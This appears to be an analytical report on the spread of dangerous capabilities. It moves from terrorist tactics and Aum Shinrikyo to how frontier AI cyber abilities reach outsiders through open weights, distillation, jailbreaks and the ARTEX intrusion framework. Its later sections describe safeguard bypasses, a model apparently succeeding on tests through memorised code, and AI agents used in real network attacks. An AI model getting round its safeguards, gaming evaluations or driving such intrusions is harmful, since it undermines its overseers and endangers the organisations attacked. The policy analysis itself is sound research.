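The links do not prove that contact causes adoption, because a group may decide on a tactic first and look for teachers afterwards. Horowitz replies that a group would not need to look for teachers if it could learn everything from a distance. This is a good argument that skill has to pass between people, but it does not show how much contact affects a group's decision to adopt a tactic. The interviewer in the CNAS exchange asked about groups that knew Hezbollah and still largely avoided suicide attacks,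 such as the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. Horowitz agreed that a connection makes adoption more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Why the Provisional IRA and ETA held back

The most experienced groups of the 1970s were slow to copy Hezbollah's suicide attacks or never did. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) names the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country. Of these, only Fatah, the PLO's largest faction, ever adopted suicide attacks, and it took almost two decades.

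The Provisional IRA is the best documented of the three. It saw itself as the rightful army of Ireland, called its units brigades and battalions, and kept important operations under its headquarters. Its own documents show that it judged an operation by the safety of its volunteers, the casualties among the security forces, the economic damage, the publicity and public reaction, and how few civilians it harmed. An attack that required a volunteer's death would fail the first of these criteria. The group forced some drivers to deliver car bombs by threatening their families, but Horowitz doesn't count this as adoption because the drivers were not members.

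Ignorance can't explain the Provisional IRA's choice, because the group studied the PLO, ETA and West Germany's Baader-Meinhof Gang when it reorganised in the 1970s. It was also good at improving its existing methods. Horowitz explains ETA's choice in the same way, by its age and bureaucracy, but in much less detail.

The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue instead that the Provisional IRA avoided the tactic because it feared losing the support of a community that hid it from the police. Horowitz answers that the group could have attacked only soldiers, as the Tamil Tigers mostly did. This answer is incomplete because a community might dislike the deaths of its own young men as much as the deaths of civilians. The list of criteria also fits a group that did not want the tactic at least as well as it fits one that could not manage it.

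### The Gillis' reanalysis

Andrea and Mauro Gilli made this distinction between will and capacity central to their criticism of Horowitz's theory. *The spread of military innovations* (Gilli and Gilli, 2014) reworked his analysis and found that it no longer supported the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him.

The Gillis objected first to age as a measure of flexibility, because much of the business research behind the theory concerns firms that are large as well as established. Horowitz had written in a footnote that size might matter but that the data were lacking. The Gillis gathered the data, sorting groups into four classes from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. They found that size either had no effect on adoption or made it more likely.

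Gilli and Gilli's (2015) second objection, in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, is that Horowitz keeps counting a group's age after it has broken up. They compare two groups that each lasted a single year, one founded in 1983 and one in 2005. Horowitz's data lists the first as 23 years old and the second as 1, although neither had time to become a bureaucracy. By the same method, a group that formed in 1970 and broke up in 1980 would count as a 36-year-old group that failed to adopt, even though it broke up before Hezbollah launched its first attack.

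His measure therefore shows how recently a group was founded, and much besides the age of groups changed over those years. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then suicide attacks were well known, and the wars that followed created new groups that may have intended to use them from the start. *Causes & Explanations of Suicide Terrorism*, a systematic review, reports more suicide attacks worldwide in 2003–2005 than in the previous 25 years. A group founded in 2003 would probably have been more likely to adopt the tactic than one founded in 1985, even if both were equally flexible.

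The third objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had reason to be interested in the tactic, and so treated the 192 that did not use it as unable to do so. The Gillis propose that groups turn to suicide attacks when a strong army makes ordinary attacks too difficult. They measured the strength of the enemy's army by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt the tactic. Once the Gillis included this factor, Horowitz's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models.

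They also found that about 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks hit security forces, 12.2 per cent hit political targets such as government offices, and 23.3 per cent hit civilians. They count the first two kinds of target as well protected, so 76.7 per cent of attacks hit well-protected targets. In their case studies of Hezbollah, the Tamil Tigers, Chechen rebels and the Provisional IRA, groups took up and dropped the tactic as the balance of forces changed.

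In the reply that Gilli and Gilli quote, Horowitz defends age as an explanation by restating his prediction that groups founded before 1981 should be less likely to adopt suicide bombing than later ones, because they already had habits when the tactic appeared. He also ran a new model that left out groups that had ended before 1987. He objects to their use of data on armoured vehicles because most targets are fixed places such as police stations, which have little to do with how many tanks a country owns, and he notes that Hamas bombed ordinary Israeli buses in the 1990s. He adds that the data stop in 2001, before the years with the most attacks. He also argues that weak groups use terrorism against strong states anyway, so a link between strong armies and suicide attacks tells us little.

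The Gillis have answers to most of these objections. They ended their analysis in 2001 because some states spent more on their armies in response to terrorism, and for the same reason they repeated the test with figures from 1981, before Hezbollah's first attack. They also checked that the armoured-vehicle figures were not just a proxy for national wealth. They admit they have no direct data on how well countries guard their buildings.

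The Gillis seem to be right about the measurement of age. A variable that counts back from 2006 can't distinguish a flexible group from a recent one, and leaving out the earliest groups doesn't remove the effect of 2001. Their own explanation is plausible but less certain, because the number of tanks is a very indirect measure of the guards outside a police station. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix finds that states with large, technologically sophisticated militaries attract more terrorist attacks of all kinds. This fits the Gillis' idea that strong armies push opponents towards terrorism, but it also partly supports Horowitz's last complaint.

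Much of the theory survives the dispute. The Gillis accept that, in general, organisation affects how military innovations spread, and deny only that the evidence shows this for suicide attacks. The story of al-Qaeda's visit to Hezbollah also does not depend on how a group's age is measured.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had no group like Hezbollah to learn from. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and had his followers work on biological and chemical weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. By the mid-1990s the sect had around 10,000 members in Japan and, by most estimates, wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited science graduates and owned its own laboratories. The police were slow to interfere because the sect was legally a religious body.

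Asahara's sect killed far fewer people than it had planned to. It tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to spread disease or toxins, and apparently killed nobody. It then concentrated on nerve agents, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where it also injured thousands. The sect had also built a plant to produce nerve agent in bulk, which never worked as intended, and bought a Russian military helicopter that it never used in an attack.

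A lack of tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. The sect's scientists could read the published literature, but neither they nor anyone they could safely ask had worked in a weapons programme. A science degree teaches only some of the skills such a project needs, and the people who had the rest had learned them in secret state programmes. Al-Qaeda could learn what it needed by visiting Hezbollah, which had already done what al-Qaeda wanted to do, but no armed group had done what Aum was attempting.

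The sect's management made learning even harder. Asahara valued loyalty, and members had reason to fear bringing him bad news. He also moved people from one ambitious project to another before they had mastered the first. Secrecy limited the work to a small group, so few colleagues could spot mistakes. The sect rushed the subway attack because its leaders expected a police raid within days.

Aum's case doesn't fit adoption capacity theory well. The group was young, rich and eager to experiment, so it would have scored well on most of Horowitz's measures. Those measures may be better at predicting which groups will try something new than which will do it well. Lin-Greenberg's slides place chemical warfare among the innovations that need little money and little organisational change, but this ranking compares states, which already have chemical industries and trained armies. A sect usually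 lacks both, so it has to do much more to use the same weapon.

We can't conclude from Aum alone that a lack of skill will always stop such a group. Aum failed mostly at the beginning, and it became more dangerous with practice until the 1995 arrests ended its work. That fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme but is unlikely to stop it. A group with a more patient leader might have learned faster.

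### Nuclear weapons and their scarce material

No group outside a government is known to have built or acquired a nuclear weapon in the eight decades since the first one was made. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from outsiders have been more successful than similar efforts for any other weapon.

In Horowitz's theory, nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but relatively little organisational change, because even a few crude ones give their owner enormous power. A state can also spread the cost over many years. According to Chavez, Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, which would allow more states to acquire the weapons.

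A lack of money doesn't always stop a determined government from building a nuclear bomb. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, North Korea built the bomb with one of the poorest economies in the world, while South Korea gave up its programme once the United States had promised to protect it. Very rich private groups have not built one, so wealth alone probably doesn't explain why only states have the bomb.

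The main obstacle for a private group seeking a nuclear weapon is obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs. Uranium ore is fairly common, but it must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Producing either material takes large industrial plants that are expensive and difficult to hide, and so far only states, or companies working under their supervision, have run them. An outsider would therefore have to steal the material, buy it from a thief or receive it from a government, and in each case it would have to come from one of a limited number of guarded stocks.

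Both groups discussed above had trouble obtaining usable uranium. A former member of al-Qaeda testified in an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, and it seems to have been dealing with swindlers. Aum bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, apparently in part because it hoped to mine uranium there. Even if the mine had succeeded, the sect had no plant to process the ore.

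Terrorists have also been kept from getting nuclear weapons because the governments that have these weapons broadly agree to withhold them. Sellers profited from the colonial gun trade, but no government gains from arming a terrorist with a nuclear bomb, which might go off in its own capital. A government that supplied the material would also risk devastating retaliation if investigators traced it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure its former enemy's poorly guarded nuclear stocks. Police in Europe seized stolen weapons-usable material in the 1990s, but the quantities were too small for a bomb.

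This record is encouraging, but the barrier may be weaker than it appears. Few groups are known to have made a serious attempt, and most have had no use for a weapon that would horrify their own supporters. A group that did obtain the material would also need people with the tacit knowledge to turn it into a working weapon. It is therefore hard to say how much of the success is due to control of the material, how much to lack of interest, and how much to lack of skill. Controlling the material also requires continuous guarding and accounting, because a single large theft could undo much of that control.

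## How, and how soon, do AI capabilities get past the developers who restrict them?

A nuclear bomb needs scarce, guarded material, but a trained AI model is a computer file. To make one, a developer runs a training program on enormous amounts of text, using thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives useful answers. Training is expensive, but the weights hold nearly all of the model's ability, so anyone with a copy can use the model without training it. They still need chips and electricity to run it.

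A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models on machines they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes several arrangements in between, but treats publication of the weights as the boundary that matters. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer tighten the model's filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

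### Licences and approved users

A gun dealer usually needs a licence from the state, but frontier AI developers in the United States and Europe mostly decide for themselves what to build and release. California's SB 53 makes them disclose how they manage risks, and the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties, as Zhang notes. Neither law requires a licence to train a model. The White House has a framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would let the government suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, though developers would still not need permission in advance.

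A "licensed" AI capability is therefore usually one whose developer has approved the user. The word can also refer to the terms attached to published weights, such as the conditions the Chinese company Moonshot AI put on large commercial uses of its open model Kimi K3. Businesses with lawyers pay attention to such terms, but the terms do very little to deter criminals.

Developers use restricted-access programmes to control who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to a post reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Anthropic wanted to create a defender-first window, a period in which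 selected defenders can use a capability before it becomes widely available. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

OpenAI instead restricted particular uses of its model. That April, it released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests unless they came from users it had vetted. This gives the public a more capable model, but if the safeguards fail, anyone with an account could get the dangerous capabilities too. OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber models for partners in a programme called Daybreak, and in November 2026 it began offering GPT-6 Cyber to some of them.

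Restrictions can also hinder defenders, because a request to examine malicious code can look much like a request to write it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, needed to analyse an attack on its systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company's staff ran into the guardrails of American frontier models, so they used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

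### Open release

Open release has probably brought more AI capability to outsiders than any other route. A company pays to train a model and then gives it away, much as Moscow gave Kalashnikovs to rebels. Moscow could stop sending rifles, but a developer can't cut off access to a model once its weights are published. It can only decline to publish the next one.

The most important release for cyber security so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published in August 2026. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it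 considered too dangerous for general release, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this test.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. But other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

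In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, so some of the model's apparent skill may have been familiarity with the code. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models, so this casts doubt on such tests in general more than on GLM-5.3 in particular.

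Open models come with few working safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Stronger safeguards on open models would help only for a while, because people who have the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most users have to rent machines or pay a company to run the model. Smaller models need much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight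 models*).

### Training on another model's answers

A company without access to a rival's weights can still collect the rival model's answers and train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. The result in some ways resembles the cheap Kalashnikovs made in workshops in Pakistan's tribal areas, although a gunsmith can take the original rifle apart and the company sees only the original model's answers. Distillation can also transfer something like tacit knowledge, because the new model learns from thousands of worked examples without anyone having to write down the rules behind them. However, the new model misses whatever those examples don't show.

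In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3. The accusation comes from a government competing with China, and Transformer points out that we don't know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds indirect support for the charge that Kimi K3's developer copied Claude's answers. The model did well on general tests but much worse at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so copying Claude's answers would yield few examples of that skill. If this is right, a developer that filters its public model also limits what its imitators can learn.

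A simpler explanation for the uneven results is that open developers had little time to catch up, because the leading closed models had improved sharply at cyberattacks only three months before Kimi K3 appeared. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a few weeks after Kimi K3, so lacking the filtered answers evidently does not hold back every open developer for long.

### Stolen weights and misused accounts

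A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would get all of its abilities at once, as the Shadow Brokers did when they obtained the NSA's hacking tools. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download. LLaMA was much less capable than today's models, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cites a leak involving Mythos in April 2026 as a sign that Anthropic's security was too weak, but that leak may not have involved the weights.

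Misusing an ordinary account is much easier than theft. The user may claim a false purpose or borrow somebody else's access, much as Colombian armed groups have people with clean records buy drones for them. The user may also find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to find one that worked generally against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but according to the publication Transformer, UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

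Safeguards have improved, although UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for some kinds of request. An outsider who misuses an account can use the newest model without paying for hardware, but the developer can monitor and close the account. Someone who intends to cause harm over several months may therefore prefer an older open model, because nobody can withdraw access to it.

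### Software that directs models

A model on its own mostly answers questions. To carry out a long task, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model use other programs, splits the work into steps and feeds the results back. Many scaffolds made for programmers are free, and attackers can use them too. *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, mentions one attacker who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold.

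A scaffold supplies some of the organisation that outsiders have often lacked, much as the Hussites' wagons did for their gunners. According to UK AISI, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent compared with a minimal scaffold. The difference seems to have shrunk since, perhaps because newer models manage more of the work themselves, though the institute also suggests that the test has become too easy to show a difference.

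Published software therefore makes every other route more useful. It also complicates safety testing, because developers test a model before release, and outsiders may later run the model with better scaffolds than the testers had.

### What falling cost does

Even if nobody published or stole a model, outsiders could eventually train their own, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. Suppose it costs C today, and better chips and methods divide the cost by k each year. After t years the cost is C/kᵗ. A group with a budget of B can afford it once C/kᵗ has fallen to B, which happens when

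t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

If the model costs $100 million today and the group has $1 million, it must wait 4.2 years when k is 3 and 2.6 years when k is 6. These values of k are illustrations, but they show how much the wait depends on the rate of progress. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, raising the budget to $10 million only halves the wait, to 2.1 years in the slower case and 1.3 in the faster one.

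Progress that makes training cheaper also helps the leading developers, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in a 2023 paper on computing efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities. More people can reach a given level of capability, while the companies with the most computing power use the same improvements to go further. If the company in the example kept spending $100 million and the group $1 million, the group would reach each new level 4.2 years after the company did. If the company's spending grew, the lag would lengthen.

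Whether the leading developers' head start should reassure us depends on the danger. An attacker who wants to break into a badly maintained network needs only a model good enough for that network, even if the leaders have better ones by then. But the leaders will probably discover new dangerous abilities first, which gives them some time to warn others and prepare.

With an open release, outsiders wait only until the release date, because the developer has already paid for the training and they pay only to run the model. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. Closed models are getting cheaper too. AI Central reports OpenAI's claim that its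 small model Luna does the work of a year-old frontier model for about 6% of the cost. That would make k about 17 for running costs, but the comparison is OpenAI's own and doesn't cover training costs.

The formula doesn't explain how open developers catch up so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and less than six months later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model with almost the same overall score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train. If efficiency alone explained the difference, the computation needed to reach a given score would be falling by a factor of well over 100 a year, which is hard to believe. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and could be much too high. Moonshot probably also benefited from coming second, because it could read published research, see which kinds of product had worked and perhaps train on other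 models' answers.

### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is the time between a restricted model reaching some level of ability and a freely available model matching it. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published a capable open counterpart four months later, though it did not fully catch up.

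Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months, based on a score that combines many tests. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This rule favors open models, because they count as having caught up even if their scores are slightly lower, as long as the difference is not statistically significant. When the researchers required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. They say even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

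In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that normally require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

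UK AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders to notice an attack. The result does not show that open developers would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

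Later that month, a test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this jump had left a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. Those models also gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

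On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's success rate may be enough for a patient attacker, since ten independent attempts at that rate would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

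The joint test was preliminary, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A member of the public would have met more refusals, so the gap in what an ordinary attacker could use was smaller than the gap in scores.

By autumn GLM-5.3 had replaced Kimi K3 as the strongest open model on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's separate cyber index.

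In November 2026 a test by the evaluation company Vals suggested the gap was much smaller. Mediafax, relaying WIRED, reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of the goals in attacks on two simulated company networks, while an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker could make roughly 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

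The difference was larger than the average suggests in the harder scenario, where models had to break into one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. The percentages are averages over the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If Vals weighted them equally, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78 per cent against 75. Two scenarios are too few to rank the models generally.

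### Why the measurements disagree

Tests of a single model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, have produced lags ranging from three months to eight.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as quoted by Transformer | The company's own claim about the V4 model | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
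| CAISI | Cyber security, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning | About 8 months |

The CAISI figure comes from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which suggests the agency may have a political agenda. CAISI also claimed that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. Even without a political agenda, CAISI could have found a longer lag because it used private tests, on which DeepSeek's model did worse than in the company's own report. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and smaller companies probably have more reason to, since they rely on good scores to get noticed.

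The lag also depends on the kind of task. UK AISI's trends report put it at four months on a general index, but up to eight on tasks that measure how long a model can work without help. The institute suggests open models may struggle more with long tasks. One unreliable step can ruin an attack that needs 32 in a row, so two models with similar scores on short tasks may differ greatly in how often they finish a long one. Vals gave credit for each goal a model reached, which makes the gap look smaller than a count of completed attacks would.

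Some of the disagreement comes from comparing a gap in time with a gap in ability. If closed models improve suddenly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still score less than half as much. This happened to Kimi K3, which appeared three months after the jump in April. If open models lag by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimates, we would not yet expect one to have matched that jump, so the wide gap found in the joint test is compatible with the estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same effect on a general index. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model available was already nine points ahead.

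Tests also differ in which closed models they include. Infosecurity Magazine reports a November test by the Israeli company A Security in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included no closed models from Anthropic. The company also ran every model inside its own four-part scaffold, which may have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker models. The best closed model found 86 per cent of the flaws, and since each test network had 14, DeepSeek's lead amounts to one flaw per network.

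The best current estimate of the lag on cyber tasks seems to be four to seven months, with a shorter lag on simple tasks and a longer one on attacks with many dependent steps. This estimate is based on models that companies have released or shown to testers. If a developer keeps a stronger model to itself for several months, the true lag behind the frontier is longer, but defenders outside the company can't use that model to prepare either.

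An open model can also be useful to attackers long before it matches the leading models. Software makers often publish a security fix before users receive it, and a skilled attacker can study the fix in the meantime to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes to the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits for six recent releases before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

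## What have outsiders done with advanced AI so far?

In July 2026 a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub. The open-source program directs AI models through network intrusions, and by the end of October state-linked hackers, extortion crews and someone who may have been working alone had all used it in attacks. ARTEX is probably the best-documented case of an AI weapon reaching outsiders, although many of its known users are not outsiders.

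ARTEX is a program with no AI model of its own. The user connects it to a model such as DeepSeek, GLM or Claude and sets a goal, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents. Security firms use similar programs for penetration testing, in which a client hires them to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Autumn-27 said ARTEX was meant only for authorised tests.

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ARTEX's main advantage to an attacker is speed. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), says that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. That speed also makes ARTEX easy to notice, because the sudden bursts of activity show up in a network's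 logs.

### The author withdraws the code

iTnews reported that Google's researchers found extortion crews using ARTEX from late August, about a month after its release. The attacks that made it famous, on South Korean banks, began in late September. CrowdStrike published its findings about them on 7 October, and Autumn-27 took the code off GitHub the next day because of the misuse.

By then other people had copies. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), which covers an FBI alert of 13 November, reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet early that month. The total was probably much higher. Another company, Infrawatch, counted over 130 variants of the program and found that the number of ARTEX servers rose sharply in early November, a month after the withdrawal. News of the bank attacks had meanwhile made more criminals aware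 of the tool.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a "Pro" version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

### State-linked users

In late November Microsoft named six groups, four linked to China and two to North Korea, that had added ARTEX to their tools. The best known, Salt Typhoon, clearly did not need ARTEX to become a capable attacker, since it had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024.

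Another of the six, Storm-0940, attacked customers of the backup service ConnectWise in October. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' systems, and that the security firm Huntress found it had succeeded in at least 162. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to all 2,250, which seems to count attempts as successes.

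The same problem affects the largest known campaign. On 17 October, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX against targets including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) twelve days later. It also gave a further figure to the news site CyberScoop, which put it in the headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). Together, the two articles give three measures of the campaign.

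| What CrowdStrike counted over 11 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Targeted | More than 200 |
| Reported compromised | About 140 |
| Confirmed activity after the break-in | 9 |

The middle figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. In the nine confirmed cases, the attackers installed a way back in and began exploring the network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. But nine may also be too low, because a security company can see less on computers that don't run its software.

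A human operator directed the Vapor Panda agents throughout, giving them instructions in Chinese. In this campaign, then, AI helped a trained spy do more work in a day, which is little evidence of what an untrained person could do with it.

State-linked groups also make ARTEX attacks harder to attribute. In December the *New York Times* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used it to breach several American agencies. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the networks as sensitive. But TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that they mostly held material from public sources and that officials said no classified information was lost. According to TechRadar, investigators suspected China partly because the attackers had used ARTEX. This is weak evidence, since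 anyone could download a copy by then.

### The bank attacker and the Seoul ring

The attacker who used ARTEX on South Korean banks was probably a real outsider. At least nine banks reported attacks or appeared in local news as targets, according to the Reuters story *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (The Business Times, 2026). The attacks affected about 40,000 customers at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan, but only 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. The FBI put the total at about 67,000 people.

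CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It also found that someone had used the attacker's AI tools to draft a CV for a security researcher in Guangdong, in southern China. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the person first entered a birth date that would make them 19 but later gave their age as 26. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. As of early October, the police had not determined whether they were looking for one person or a group.

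It is hard to say how much Anthropic's model, Claude, helped the attacker. Several news reports say that the attacker used Claude as well as ARTEX. The attacker certainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but CrowdStrike found that some of those sessions ran on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

The attacker also asked the AI where people sell stolen Korean data. An experienced data thief would presumably have known.

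That October, police in Seoul caught seven people who are a clearer example of outsiders. Police accused them of breaking into more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private schools and golf courses, from September 2025 onwards and taking 8.2 million records. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the ring used AI on 60 of its targets. The ring demanded a total of 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 organisations. Only one paid, and it paid $226, according to a broadcaster cited in Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*.

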